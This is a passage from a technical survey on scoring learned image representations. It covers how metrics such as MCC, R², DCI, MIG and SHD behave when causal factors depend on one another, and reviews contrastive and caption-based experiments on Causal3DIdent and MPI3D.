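D or InfoM should never be reported alone. In Carbonneau and colleagues' tests with a lasso probe, a code of pure noise scored more than 0.3 on both D and C, and only the poor predictions revealed the problem. A useful minimum is therefore one score each for modularity, compactness and explicitness, all from the same trained networks. If resources allow, both DCI and InfoMEC are worth computing, because there is weaker evidence that a method is better if it leads on only one of them.

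Carbonneau and colleagues also recommend reporting results separately for each factor. An average of 0.7 could mean that the code captures all seven factors only moderately well, or that it captures five perfectly and misses two, such as object shape and size. Printing the whole table of importances or mutual informations takes little space and lets readers see when a low MIG comes from an angle that the code represents twice.

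The researcher should report these settings with the scores: the probe and how it was tuned, the scaling of importances, the estimator or bins, the rule for dropping unused numbers, the code length and the number of test images. Some scores involve random sampling, so the researcher should repeat the measurement on the same network and report that spread separately from the spread across training seeds. Joshi and colleagues advise running a random code of the same length through the same procedure for comparison. If the random code scores 0.3, a trained encoder that scores 0.4 is only 0.1 better than random.

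## Scoring a representation when the factors depend on one another

If a ball's hue depends on the lamp's, a code number that encodes only the ball's hue also carries information about the lamp. Many scores penalize any such overlap, so researchers in causal representation learning mostly use the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which compares single code numbers with single factors, and R², the share of a factor's variance that a probe explains. Joshi and colleagues reviewed 62 papers on causal representation learning and nonlinear ICA from 2020 to 2025 and found that 25 relied on MCC, nine on R² and two on DCI. MCC and R² can also mislead when factors are dependent, each in a different way.

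### How MCC and R² work

Computing MCC takes three steps:

1. Compute the absolute correlation between every factor and every code number over the test images.
2. Match each factor with a different code number so that the matched correlations have the largest possible sum.
3. Average the matched correlations.

The second step pairs each factor with a different code number, choosing the pairing with the highest average correlation across all factors. Suppose the lamp's hue has correlations of 0.9 and 0.8 with the first and second code numbers, and the ball's hue has correlations of 0.8 and 0.3. Pairing the lamp with the first number and the ball with the second gives an average of 0.6. The reverse pairing gives 0.8, so MCC is 0.8.

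The usual choice is Pearson correlation, which ignores the scale and sign of a code number but drops if the code number's relationship to the factor is nonlinear. Spearman correlation uses only the ranks, so it ignores any nonlinearity that preserves or reverses the order. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) reports both, and a third version using the randomized dependence coefficient, which can also detect relationships that rise and then fall.

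Chen and colleagues' scores for CausalVerse include an over-complete MCC, for codes with more numbers than there are factors. *Identifiable World Models from Pretrained Diffusion Representations* (2026) gives a formula that still matches each factor to a different code number and leaves the surplus numbers unmatched. The longer the code, the more likely the matching is to find a high correlation by chance. For a random code of m numbers and n test images, Joshi and colleagues estimate that MCC is at least about √(2 ln m / n). With 64 numbers and 500 images, the estimate is 0.13, and their simulations gave higher values. With 25,000 test images, as in Causal3DIdent, the estimate falls to 0.02.

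A code with fewer dimensions than there are factors can instead score too high. Joshi and colleagues' version of MCC averages only over matched pairs of code dimensions and factors, so an encoder that kept only one of ten factors still scored 1. Dividing the summed correlations by the number of factors would have given 0.1.

R² compares the probe's squared error on held-out images with the variance of the factor:

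R² = 1 − (mean squared error) / (variance of the factor).

R² is 1 for a probe that predicts perfectly, 0 for one that always guesses the average, and negative for one that does worse than that. The probe may be linear or nonlinear, and it may read the whole code or only one block of it.

The right score depends on what the identifiability theorem guarantees. If it guarantees recovery of each factor up to order and scale, Pearson MCC is the natural test. If each factor may also be transformed by its own invertible function, Spearman MCC is the natural test. If the theorem allows an affine mixture of all factors, the R² of a linear probe is appropriate, while a nonlinear probe is appropriate for block-identifiability. *Towards Identifiable Representations under Misspecified Structure* (2026) likewise uses MCC for single factors and R² for subspaces.

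A high R² for the content factors shows that the block encodes them, but block-identifiability also requires that the block exclude everything else. Researchers usually test this second requirement by checking that the same block predicts the style factors poorly. When a method assigns part of the code to each factor, as CITRIS does, they can arrange the R² values in a table with one row per part and one column per factor. The diagonal entries should be near 1 and the off-diagonal entries near 0. A paper that reduces the table to one diagonal and one off-diagonal score should state whether the off-diagonal score is an average or a maximum, because an average can hide a single large entry.

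### The rotated pair

The same representation can get very different scores. The 45-degree rotation from the first section turns two independent standard Gaussians into w₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and w₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2. A linear probe can undo the rotation, so R² is 1 for both factors. Each code number has an absolute correlation of 1/√2 with each factor, so MCC is 0.71 however the code numbers are matched to the factors. DCI disentanglement is 0 because each code number matters equally for both factors, and MIG is 0 because both code numbers are equally informative about each factor.

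The R² of 1 correctly shows that no information is missing, and the two scores of 0 correctly show that nothing has been separated. The MCC of 0.71 is the lowest that any rotation of two such factors can produce, although it could be mistaken for partial success. A rotation by an angle θ between 0 and 90 degrees gives an MCC equal to the larger of cos θ and sin θ. Four factors mixed in equal parts would give 0.5, so the MCC for the same degree of mixing depends on the number of factors.

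A disentangled code can score almost as low. An encoder that returns z₁³ and z₂³ has separated the factors perfectly, but its Pearson MCC is 0.77, because the correlation between a standard Gaussian and its cube is 3/√15. Spearman MCC distinguishes the two cases, since it is 1 for the cubes and 0.69 for the rotated pair.

### Leakage through dependence

Now suppose the two factors are jointly Gaussian with a correlation of 0.9. A code that contains only the first factor predicts the second with an R² of 0.9² = 0.81, even though the encoder has captured nothing about the second factor beyond what can be predicted from the first.

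Yao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?*, derive the general formula for a linear causal link. If ball hue = a · lamp hue + u₂, and a code number holds only the lamp's hue, then

R²(ball) = R²(lamp) · a² Var(lamp) / (a² Var(lamp) + Var(u₂)).

The fraction on the right depends only on the scene, so reducing the noise in the ball's hue raises the score even if the encoder doesn't change. Yao and colleagues conclude that R² measures how predictable a factor is, not whether the method has identified it.

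This explains a puzzling result from the simulated data that von Kügelgen and colleagues also used to study code length. The data had five content and five style variables. The content was Gaussian, and in the hardest setting the style was centred on a linear function of the content. To test their theorem, they fitted a nonlinear probe, kernel ridge regression, to the encoder's five-number code.

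The probe predicted the content almost perfectly in every setting, with an R² between 0.98 and 1.00. For style, R² was at most 0.07 when all variables were independent. It rose to 0.37 when the variables were correlated within each group, and to 0.80 when style also depended on content. A linear probe gave nearly the same R² for style in that last setting, 0.78.

Because style depends on content here, an encoder that isolated the content perfectly would still have a style R² well above zero, so a score of 0.80 does not by itself show a failure to remove style. Suppose each style variable were the sum of five independent content variables and a noise term, all with variance 1. The content would then explain 5/6 of the style variance, and a perfect content code would get a style R² of 0.83.

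Dependence does not explain the 0.37, however, because content and style were still independent in that setting. A pure content code would have scored about 0. Von Kügelgen and colleagues attribute the 0.37 to the spare capacity of the five-number code. Spare capacity may also have raised the score in the hardest setting, so the 0.80 could reflect both harmless dependence and some real leakage. The theorem's central claim, that the code captures the content, is well supported, but testing whether it captures nothing else requires a better measure than the style R².

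### The dispute over MCC and R²

Dependence between factors also distorts MCC. The table shows four codes for two Gaussian factors, first when the factors are independent and then when their correlation is 0.9. R² is averaged over both factors and comes from a linear probe that takes the whole code as input.

| Code | MCC, independent | MCC, correlated | R², independent | R², correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
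| Each factor on its own | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Each factor plus half of the other | 0.89 | 0.99 | 1 | 1 |
| The 45-degree rotated pair | 0.71 | 0.60 | 1 | 1 |
| The first factor, stored twice | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.91 |

The second row shows the case that worries Joshi and colleagues. The encoder is equally entangled in both columns, but correlation between the factors raises its MCC from 0.89 to 0.99, close to that of a perfect code. Yao and colleagues state that a code with two linearly mixed factors gets an MCC of exactly 1, but Joshi and colleagues' formula shows that this is true only in the limit, as the correlation approaches 1.

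The rotated pair's MCC instead falls as the correlation between the factors rises, because w₂ is the difference between two factors that are becoming more alike, and this difference has little correlation with either. Correlation therefore makes MCC unreliable, since the score can be too high or too low, but inflation is the more dangerous error for someone who wants to show that a method works.

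Joshi and colleagues recommend R² for correlated factors, while Yao and colleagues warn against it, because they are concerned with different failures. Joshi and colleagues compare encoders that retain all the factors, and R² stays at 1 for these however strongly the factors correlate. Yao and colleagues consider a code that should contain one factor and exclude another. If the two factors are dependent, the excluded factor can be predicted from the code even when the code contains only the other one, so a high R² looks like leakage. R² is therefore a good test of whether a representation retains dependent factors, but not of whether it separates them.

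MCC and R² are still in use despite both critiques. *Identifiable World Models from Pretrained Diffusion Representations*, from October 2026, uses MCC for single factors and R² for blocks. There are reasonable grounds for keeping them. Joshi and colleagues find MCC, R² and DCI reliable when the factors are independent and the code has one number per factor, and they studied hand-built codes with continuous factors, not trained networks. Low scores are also still informative, because dependence between factors can only help a probe predict them. If a flexible probe with enough data cannot predict a content factor, the encoder has probably lost it.

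### Why a correct causal code can score badly

Scores designed for independent factors have the opposite weakness, because they can give a correct code a low score. *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2024) uses fruit as an example. A code number that records only that a fruit is shaped like a banana also reveals that it is probably yellow. If a code number is modular only when it carries information about a single factor, no number can be both modular and fully informative about shape.

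Correlation between factors lowers MIG even for a flawless code, which stores each factor in its own number. Suppose two factors each have two equally common values and agree in 95 per cent of images, a correlation of 0.9. The number that stores a factor gives 1 bit of information about it, but the other number gives 0.71 bits, so MIG is only 0.29. InfoM, the modularity part of InfoMEC, falls to 0.17.

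DCI is less sensitive to ordinary correlation, because a probe that has the number that encodes a factor gains nothing from the others. But DCI lowers the score of a perfect code when one factor fully determines another. If the second factor is the cube of the first, a nonlinear probe can predict either factor from either number. The importances then spread over both numbers, and Joshi and colleagues show that disentanglement falls below 1. The physical scenes in CAUSAL3D and CausalVerse have similar deterministic links, although most of them involve more than two factors.

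*Disentangling by Factorising* (2018), which introduced the FactorVAE score, already acknowledges that its definition of disentanglement does not allow correlations among the factors and suits synthetic data better than most realistic data.

Dependence among the factors does not always explain a low score. *Towards Unsupervised Causal Representation Learning via Latent Additive Noise Model Causal Autoencoders* (Ong, Lim and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method called LANCA and tests it on Flow, a set of simulated images of water running out of a container. LANCA's MIG was 0.015, which the paper calls expected because MIG rewards independence. But CausalVAE, another causal method, reached 0.770 on the same images when it was trained with labels. The dependence among the factors was the same for both methods, so it cannot account for most of the gap.

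Scores based on interventions can go wrong in a similar way. The interventional robustness score, for example, checks whether the code for one factor stays stable when other factors change. Ong and colleagues leave it out for scenes with direct causal links, since intervening on a cause should change its effect. If changing the lamp also changes the ball's hue, a correct code must change for both factors, and a score that requires stability would wrongly penalize it. This objection doesn't apply if the experimenter holds the hue fixed while changing the lamp, because the code for the hue should then stay the same.

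### Scoring the learned graph

Some methods also return a causal graph, which researchers usually score with the structural Hamming distance (SHD), the number of arrows one would have to add, remove or reverse to turn the learned graph into the true one. Some implementations count a reversed arrow as two errors. As with MCC, the code numbers must first be matched to factors, and a wrong match can produce errors in a graph that is otherwise correct. *Identifiable World Models from Pretrained Diffusion Representations* instead counts correct, spurious and missing arrows separately, which shows what kind of mistake a method makes.

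A structural Hamming distance (SHD) is hard to interpret without knowing how many arrows the true graph has. In Pendulum's images, a pendulum's angle and a light's position determine the length and position of a shadow. Ong and colleagues report an average SHD of 4.0 for LANCA on this dataset, which is better than CausalVAE's 5.3 without labels and 7.4 with them. However, the true graph has only four arrows, so a method that returned no arrows would also score 4. Ong and colleagues also report the structural intervention distance, which counts the pairs of variables for which the learned graph leads to a wrong prediction about the effect of an intervention.

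A perfect SHD is not evidence of a good code either. Suppose the lamp's hue influences the ball's hue, and the encoder returns the lamp's hue and the sum of the two hues. The sum is entangled, but it still depends on the lamp's hue, so a causal discovery method can correctly draw one arrow from the lamp's hue to the sum, which gives an SHD of 0. Yao and colleagues demonstrate the same effect numerically and advise against scoring a graph without also scoring the variables. Gamella and colleagues score both, reporting SHD next to MCC.

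### Remedies

The most direct remedy is to train on dependent factors but test on images whose factors were drawn independently. A code then gets no credit for a factor it predicts only through correlation, so the code that held only the first of two correlated factors scores 0 on the second instead of 0.81. Gamella and colleagues' extra photographs for CITRIS served this purpose. Causal3DIdent makes such a test easy to approximate because no factor influences another in its teapot images, but these cover only one of the seven shapes.

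The probe must also be fitted on independent factors. A probe fitted on the correlated data would learn to predict the second factor as 0.9 times the first. On independent data, its squared error would be 1 + 0.81 = 1.81 times the factor's variance, giving an R² of −0.81. Independent sampling also produces combinations that were rare or absent during training, so a low score may reflect unfamiliar images as well as entanglement.

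Even then, an average over all factors can hide the problem. *On Disentangled Representations Learned From Correlated Data* (2020) describes models trained on images in which two factors were correlated. The usual scores did not clearly rise or fall as the correlation got stronger, whether or not the factors were also correlated in the test images. But DCI computed on only those two factors showed that the codes mixed them. Scores for the dependent factors are therefore worth reporting separately.

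If new images are not available, the researcher can compute a baseline from the factor record by training the same kind of probe to predict style from the true content, then compare its score with the score for the code. In von Kügelgen and colleagues' hardest setting, a baseline near 0.80 would have suggested that dependence explained the whole score, while one of 0.50 would have pointed to real leakage.

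This comparison can miss some leaks, so a stronger version gives the probe both the true content and the code. If the code contains only content, adding it should not improve the prediction of style. For example, if a content factor and a style factor have a correlation of 0.9, content alone predicts style with an R² of 0.81. If one number in the code equals the content factor plus half the style factor, a probe given both can subtract the content and recover the style exactly. R² then rises to 1, showing that the code contains style.

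Yao and colleagues turn this idea into a score called T-MEX (test-based measurement exclusivity). For each factor and each part of the code, a statistical test checks whether the two are still related once all the other factors are known. T-MEX is the number of results that differ from what the theory predicts, so lower is better. In a simulation, they trained encoders to isolate the first of three causally linked factors:

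| Encoder | T-MEX | R², factor 1 | R², factor 2 | R², factor 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.12 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Insufficiently trained | 1.18 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Fully trained, then deliberately contaminated | 2.00 | 0.94 | 0.54 | 0.66 |

The contaminated code was made by adding factors 2 and 3 to the good one, but it predicts those two factors worse than the good code does. Selecting only for a low R² on the unwanted factors would therefore pick the wrong encoder. T-MEX ranks the three encoders sensibly, and the good encoder's score of 0.12 is close to the 0.1 false alarms expected by chance, on average, from two tests that should find nothing and each have a 5 per cent false-alarm rate.

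T-MEX counts leaks without measuring their size, so with enough data a negligible leak counts as much as a serious one, while a weak test can miss both. It also handles deterministic links poorly. In the spring scene, the weight and stiffness determine the deformation, so once they are known, the deformation has no variation left to test.

Almudévar and Ortega redefine disentanglement along similar lines. They call a code number minimal if it gives no further information about the image once its factor is known, and sufficient if it contains all the information the image has about that factor. A minimal number for shape may therefore indicate that a banana is probably yellow, but it must not help distinguish green bananas from yellow ones. Minimality also rules out information about unrecorded features such as shadows, and T-MEX does not check for this.

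If the renderer or apparatus is available, a researcher can instead intervene on a factor and check how the code changes. Repainting the ball should change only the number for the ball's hue. Changing the lamp and letting the ball respond should change both numbers, while changing the lamp with the ball's hue held fixed should change only the lamp's number. Ong and colleagues apply a version of this test to generated images. When they varied the light in LANCA's Pendulum model, the shadow moved and the pendulum stayed still. When they varied the shadow, the model produced physically impossible scenes, as expected if it can change an effect without changing its cause. They judged these images by eye, but the same test could be scored using pairs of images with recorded factors.

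## Two experiments that test a theory on these images

Researchers can also use recorded factors to test a theorem that predicts which factors a code should contain. They train an encoder and check whether its code contains those factors. Two groups have done this for contrastive learning. Von Kügelgen and colleagues paired altered copies of the same image. *On the Value of Cross-Modal Misalignment in Multimodal Representation Learning* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) instead pairs images with captions, some of which omit or misstate factors.

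Both groups predict that the code keeps the content, the factors the two views share, and drops the style.

### Why the code should keep only what the views share

Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove their theorem for an idealised loss. For an encoder g, an image x and its partner x̃, it is

loss = E‖g(x) − g(x̃)‖² − H(g(x)).

The first term is the average squared distance between the two codes of a pair. The second, the entropy H, is larger the more evenly the codes spread out. Each code has one number between 0 and 1 for each content factor, so the entropy is highest when the codes are spread uniformly over all possible values.

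The proof first shows that an encoder can minimise both terms at once. This encoder extracts the content from the image and applies the Darmois construction from the first section, which turns the content into independent uniform numbers. Every optimal encoder must therefore give both views of a pair the same code and spread its codes uniformly. The code cannot depend on style, because if the lamp's hue affected it, the two views in some pairs with different lamp hues would get different codes. The code also loses no content, because it is a smooth function of the n content factors and its values fill an n-dimensional box uniformly.

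In a 2026 revision of their paper, Cai and colleagues give a counterexample to that final step, using two uniform content factors, u₁ and u₂. The first map sends each pair (u₁, u₂) to the point in a disc at distance √u₁ from the centre and angle 4πu₂, so the angle goes round the disc twice as u₂ runs from 0 to 1. These points cover the disc evenly, and a second smooth map spreads the disc evenly over a square. The resulting code is uniform and its loss is zero, yet scenes with u₂ = 0.2 and u₂ = 0.7 share a code if they have the same u₁.

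Cai and colleagues therefore claim only local recovery. The code distinguishes small changes in content around almost every scene, but two scenes that are far apart may still share a code. They claimed more in an earlier version, as did others whose proofs they built on, including von Kügelgen and colleagues.

The recorded factors would make a fold of this kind detectable. A probe could only narrow u₂ down to two values half a unit apart, and its best prediction, halfway between them, would give an R² of only 0.25. In the simulations that Cai and colleagues tabulate, every factor that the code should keep according to the theory has an R² of at least 0.95. These networks therefore did not learn such a fold, although the proof does not rule it out.

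### Altering the picture or the scene

Von Kügelgen and colleagues trained a ResNet18, a standard 18-layer image network, to encode each Causal3DIdent image as eight numbers. They made pairs of images in two ways. In one, they altered the finished image, as practitioners do, by distorting its colours, rotating it or cropping it at random. In the other, they changed chosen factors directly, using the lookup described earlier. They ran each version with three seeds.

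The table's class column gives a classifier's accuracy. Random guessing among seven equally common classes would score 0.14. The other columns give R², averaged over the axes for object position and rotation.

| How the two views differ | Class | Object position | Spotlight position | Object hue | Spotlight hue | Background hue | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour distortion | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.33 |
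| Small crops | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Small crops and colour distortion | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| Hues changed directly | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.91 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| Positions changed directly | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.46 | 0.00 | 0.97 | 0.29 |
| Positions and hues changed directly | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.32 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.34 |

With small crops alone, the code predicts the background hue perfectly but the class no better than guessing. Two crops of one picture usually show the same background colour, so the encoder can match them by that colour and ignore the object. Colour distortion alone removes this shortcut but leaves everything in its place, so the encoder can match the views by layout instead. With both alterations, neither shortcut works well, and class accuracy rises to 1.00. This combination also works best for contrastive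 learning on ordinary photographs, but there researchers see only the accuracy and have to guess what the encoder used instead of the object.

The colour shortcut probably does not fully explain the crop results. When von Kügelgen and colleagues changed the positions directly, class accuracy was perfect even though the background hue was almost as good a clue. A small crop can miss the object entirely, and then the two views do not share its class. Reizinger, Balestriero and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, identify this as a general gap between theory and practice. Theorists model augmentations as changes to the factors, while practitioners apply them to the pixels, and the usual models cannot represent heavy crops.

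### Which half of the prediction held

The direct changes support the prediction that the code drops style, although some of the scores look too high. When all three hues changed, the code should have dropped the object's hue, but the R² for predicting that hue was 0.30. Class influences hue in Causal3DIdent, and the sampling rules imply that class alone explains about 30 per cent of the variance in the object's hue. The code could therefore produce this score without containing any hue information beyond the class.

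The same calculation works for position. Class alone explains about 46 per cent of the variance in y and none in x or z, which averages 0.15 across the three coordinates. The code scored 0.16 when the positions changed.

The results gave less support to the prediction that the code keeps all the content. When only the hues changed, each object's rotation was meant to stay the same, so the code should have kept it, but its R² was 0.30, barely above the 0.28 that class alone would give. When only the positions changed, the code should have kept the spotlight's hue, but its R² was 0.00.

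The code's length cannot explain why rotation is missing, because the code has eight numbers and there are eight content factors (the class, three position coordinates, three angles and the spotlight's position). Errors in the lookup are not enough to explain it either, because they also affected x and y, which the code captured well.

Reizinger and colleagues use the term dimensional collapse when a network fails to learn some of the latent information, and add that identifiability theory cannot yet explain it. Von Kügelgen and colleagues suspect too few negative examples in the case of z, and this could also have contributed here. If class and position already distinguish all the images in a batch, the encoder gains little by adding the angles.

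With small crops and colour distortion, the code preserved the spotlight's position as well as class. The position scored 0.93, too high to be a by-product of other factors. In teapot images, which make up a seventh of the dataset, the spotlight's position is unrelated to every other factor, so a code with no direct information about the spotlight could score at most 1 − 1/7 = 0.86. The encoder probably used shadows and shading, which often survive both alterations.

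Sharma (2024), who led these experiments, summarises them in *Towards Disentangled Representation Learning in Practice* by saying that common augmentations preserve class but tend to discard position, hue and rotation. This fits the results for hue, but the scores for spotlight position (0.93) and object position (0.69) are too high for position to count as discarded. Sharma also says that the choice of augmentations entirely determines what the code contains. The results for rotation contradict this, because the code lost rotation even though the views shared it.

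Sharma is still right that an encoder tuned for recognising objects may discard information that another task needs, such as the location of an object in front of a self-driving car. Class accuracy would not reveal this loss. All three direct changes in the table gave perfect accuracy, but one code contained the spotlight's position, another contained the background's hue, and the third contained almost nothing about either.

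### The repeat on photographs, and the theorem's assumptions

Von Kügelgen and colleagues repeated the test on MPI3D-real, whose factors are independent, so one cannot be predicted indirectly from another. But even with all the labels, the network could not reliably learn two of the factors, including shape, the closest equivalent to object class. The repeat can therefore show how augmentations affect colours, camera height and joint angles, but it is a poor test of the main result, that class information is retained when crops and colour distortion are combined.

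The main result also lies outside the theorem, because the theorem assumes continuous factors and object class is a category. The lookup also keeps the content only approximately equal in both views. According to Reizinger and colleagues, almost all identifiability results assume unlimited data, unlimited batch sizes and perfect training, which no experiment has. The experiment shows that the theorem is a useful guide to what an encoder will drop. The experiment is weaker evidence about what an encoder will keep, because any of these unmet assumptions could explain missing content.

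### Captions that omit or misstate factors

A caption usually describes only part of a picture, and sometimes describes it wrongly. Cai and colleagues call the omissions "selection bias" and the errors "perturbation bias". In their example, the caption for a picture of a large black cat describes it as a red cat. The caption omits the size and gets the colour wrong, so the animal's shape is the only factor it describes correctly.

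They predict that the image and text encoders will keep only the factors that captions always describe faithfully. A factor that captions omit cannot help because the text encoder has no access to it. Encoding a factor that captions sometimes misstate would make the two codes disagree, so the best encoders drop it too. The idealised loss resembles the earlier one but uses the average entropy of the two codes instead of the entropy of one.

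Unlike the theorem of von Kügelgen and colleagues, this result holds for any causal graph among the described factors. A mistake in a caption changes the description but not the scene. If a caption misstates the lamp's hue, the ball in the picture stays the same colour, even if the lamp influences the ball's hue. A factor that captions misstate can therefore be a cause of one that they describe correctly.

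For MPI3D-Complex, Cai and colleagues generated the captions from the recorded factors. They assigned words to the values of five factors (colour, shape, size, camera height and background) and inserted them into one of three sentence templates. Image 200,000, the large green croissant from earlier, could be captioned "A large size croissant in green." The captions never mention the two joint angles, which Cai and colleagues treat as belonging to the image alone. Their list of caption words gives background phrases for camera height, almost certainly by mistake.

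In the first series of experiments, captions mentioned only colour, then also shape, and so on until they covered all five factors. In the second, captions always mentioned all five factors, but more and more of the factors were unreliable, starting with the background, until only colour was reliable. For an unreliable factor, the program drew a new value at random 90 per cent of the time.

Cai and colleagues trained on 414,720 images with three seeds per setting. They scored the codes with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures how well predicted categories agree with true ones. It is 1 for perfect prediction and about 0 for guessing, however many categories there are. They abbreviate it to MCC, but it is unrelated to the mean correlation coefficient, which has the same abbreviation.

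The results on MPI3D-Complex follow the prediction closely. With a nonlinear probe, factors that captions described faithfully generally scored high, and factors that captions omitted or misstated scored low. A linear probe could also easily read colour, shape, camera height and background when captions described them faithfully. The code contained size too, but the linear probe had more difficulty reading it.

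An encoder trained on captions that mention only colour would pass any test of colour recognition. Comparing its code with the recorded factors shows that the code contains little about the object's shape, although the shape is visible in every photograph.

### Code length in the caption experiments

Cai and colleagues also varied the length of the code for captions that mention only colour. A single number was too few to predict colour well, while two to four numbers predicted it almost perfectly. A likely reason is that their training loss compares codes by cosine similarity, which depends only on direction. A single number has two possible directions, positive and negative, so this loss does not train an encoder to separate all four colours.

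The extra numbers did not noticeably improve the prediction of omitted factors. In the simulation by von Kügelgen and colleagues, by contrast, the code also captured style when it had spare capacity. However, the factors within each group were correlated in that simulation, while those in MPI3D-Complex are independent.

Cai and colleagues also show the effect of dependence between factors in their own simulations. They trained a five-number code on descriptions that covered three of ten factors. R² for the other seven was at most 0.04 when the factors were independent, but reached 0.43 when they were correlated. R² for the three described factors was at least 0.96 in both cases.

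### What causal links change

The second image set goes by the name Causal3DIdent, but Cai and colleagues rendered their own 100,000 images from a different causal graph. The object's class influences nothing, and its horizontal and vertical positions take only three values each. With x and y as these positions (0, 1 or 2), p as the spotlight's position, and each u as independent uniform noise between 0 and 1, the hues are

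object hue = (x + y)/6 + u₁/3,

spotlight hue = (p + u₂)/2,

background hue = (p + spotlight hue + u₃)/3.

The captions describe up to seven factors, which the researchers added one at a time in the order of the table's first seven rows. The captions never mention the three rotation angles. The table's last column, calculated from the equations, gives the share of a factor's variance (R²) that the factors above it explain. A code could reach this R² without containing the factor itself.

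| Factor | Wording in the captions | Score when described faithfully | Share explained by earlier factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class | Seven names | High | None |
| Horizontal position | Left, center or right | High | None |
| Vertical position | Top, mid or bottom | High | None |
| Spotlight position | Five directions | Fairly high | None |
| Object hue | Up to 10 colour names | Fairly high | 0.40 from x, 0.80 from x and y |
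| Spotlight hue | Up to 147 colour names | Fairly high, with some loss | 0.50 from p |
| Background hue | Up to 954 colour names | Fairly high | 0.64 from p, 0.71 with spotlight hue |
| Rotation | Never mentioned | Low | None |

When captions mentioned only class, the probe could predict only class. When they also mentioned the horizontal position, the object's hue became partly predictable even though no caption mentioned it. Mentioning the spotlight's position likewise made the spotlight and background hues partly predictable, and both effects are expected from the equations.

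In the second setting, with captions that give class and horizontal position, an R² of about 0.40 for the object's hue would be consistent with the theory, while a clearly higher one would suggest that the code contained some hue information of its own. The code had room for this information because it had three numbers for two described factors.

When the program replaced the hue in the caption with a random one, the object's position still helped predict the true hue in the image. It did not help predict the hue in the text, because the replacement had broken the link between position and that hue. The image code could therefore predict the hue through the causal link without information from the captions.

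The captions describe the continuous spotlight position with only five equally wide directions, but knowing which fifth of its range a uniform variable lies in already explains 1 − 1/25 = 96 per cent of its variance. A high R² for spotlight position is therefore no evidence that the code contains more detail than the captions.

One result went against the theory. The choice among the five sentence templates affects only the text, so under the theory neither encoder should represent it. But a probe could partly predict the template from the text code, especially when captions omitted factors. Rotation, which affects only the image, was much harder to predict.

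### How severe the caption tests were

The test of misstated factors was easier than it looks, because a misstated factor was almost the same as an omitted one. On MPI3D-Complex, when shape was unreliable, the program kept the original value in 10 per cent of captions and drew it again by chance in another 22.5 per cent. Captions were therefore right about shape 32.5 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. For size, they were right 55 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. On Causal3DIdent, the program redrew every unreliable factor for every caption, so the captions contained no information about the true values of those factors.

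The theorem implies that the best encoders drop a factor even if captions misstate it only one time in a hundred, since any disagreement between the codes raises the loss. A real network might well keep such a factor because the captions are almost always right about it. Captions with error rates of 1, 5 and 20 per cent would test this. MPI3D-Complex would suit the test because its factors are independent, so a network could not predict one from the others.

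The theory also fails more severely on discrete data than the good results suggest. The theorem assumes continuous factors, but the five factors that the MPI3D-Complex captions describe have only 4 × 4 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 288 combinations. With three templates, there are at most 864 different full captions, so a text encoder can produce at most 864 different codes. Such a code has an entropy of minus infinity under the convention that Cai and colleagues use in their proof. This makes the idealised loss infinite for every possible encoder, so the theorem cannot identify a best one.

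The networks could still learn because they trained on a different loss, which compares each pair with a finite batch of other examples. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that the two losses may have different best encoders, even with unlimited batches. The image experiments therefore show that the prediction holds in conditions the theorem does not cover, but they do not confirm the theorem itself. The simulations with continuous factors test it more closely.

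The theory suggests that collecting more image and caption pairs will not restore a factor that the captions keep omitting. But omissions can help when the distribution of factors shifts after training. In one simulation, Cai and colleagues shifted the distribution of two factors, and encoders trained on descriptions that omitted suitable factors classified better. Without this shift, describing more factors improved predictions.

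Cai and colleagues also looked for the effect in two OpenCLIP models, which other researchers had trained on LAION-400M, a large set of captioned web images. The models were better at recognising concepts that captions often mention, such as animals and objects, than concepts they rarely mention, such as emotions. This fits the theory, but emotions may also be rarer in the pictures or harder to see, and nobody recorded which pictures showed them. With MPI3D-Complex, the researchers could remove shape from the captions without changing the photographs, so they could attribute the drop in the score for shape to the captions.

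## How current methods score

Most papers that use these image sets compare a new method with older ones instead of testing a theorem. By 2026, the best methods scored almost perfectly on Shapes3D but not on the MPI3D sets. On CausalVerse, whose factors are causally linked, several methods kept nearly all the information about the factors but mixed them together.

### Flow matching on rendered images

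Flow matching trains a network to turn random noise into an image. Let n be noise and y a compressed version of an image. The straight path between them passes through (1 − t)n + ty at time t, and the network learns to predict the velocity along it, y − n. To generate an image, a program starts from fresh noise and follows the predicted velocities.

*Disentangled Representation Learning via Flow Matching* (Chi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses this process to learn a code. The encoder returns 20 numbers for each image, and small networks turn each number into a token that the flow network uses when predicting the velocity. Near the start of the path, the flow network's other input is almost all noise, so the tokens must supply most of the information about the image.

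Two tokens could still describe the same factor, so Chi and colleagues divide the velocity among the tokens, with shares that add up to 1 at each location in the image, and penalise overlap between the parts. The overlap disappears only if each location belongs to a single token, so the penalty favours tokens that control different regions. The penalty therefore suits the floor and wall hues of Shapes3D better than an object's colour and shape, which affect the same region.

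The method trains on single images without factor labels, but it uses a compression network trained beforehand. The table gives the FactorVAE score and then DCI disentanglement. DisCo-GAN builds on a generator trained alongside a second network that learns to tell generated images from real ones. EncDiff and DyGA use diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise in many steps.

| Method | Cars3D | Shapes3D | MPI3D-toy |
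|---|---|---|---|
| FactorVAE | 0.91 / 0.16 | 0.84 / 0.61 | 0.15 / 0.24 |
| DisCo-GAN | 0.86 / 0.27 | 0.88 / 0.71 | 0.37 / 0.29 |
| EncDiff | 0.77 / 0.28 | 1.00 / 0.97 | 0.87 / 0.69 |
| DyGA | 0.94 / 0.41 | 1.00 / 0.94 | 0.93 / 0.63 |
| Flow matching | 0.98 / 0.49 | 1.00 / 0.98 | 0.93 / 0.71 |

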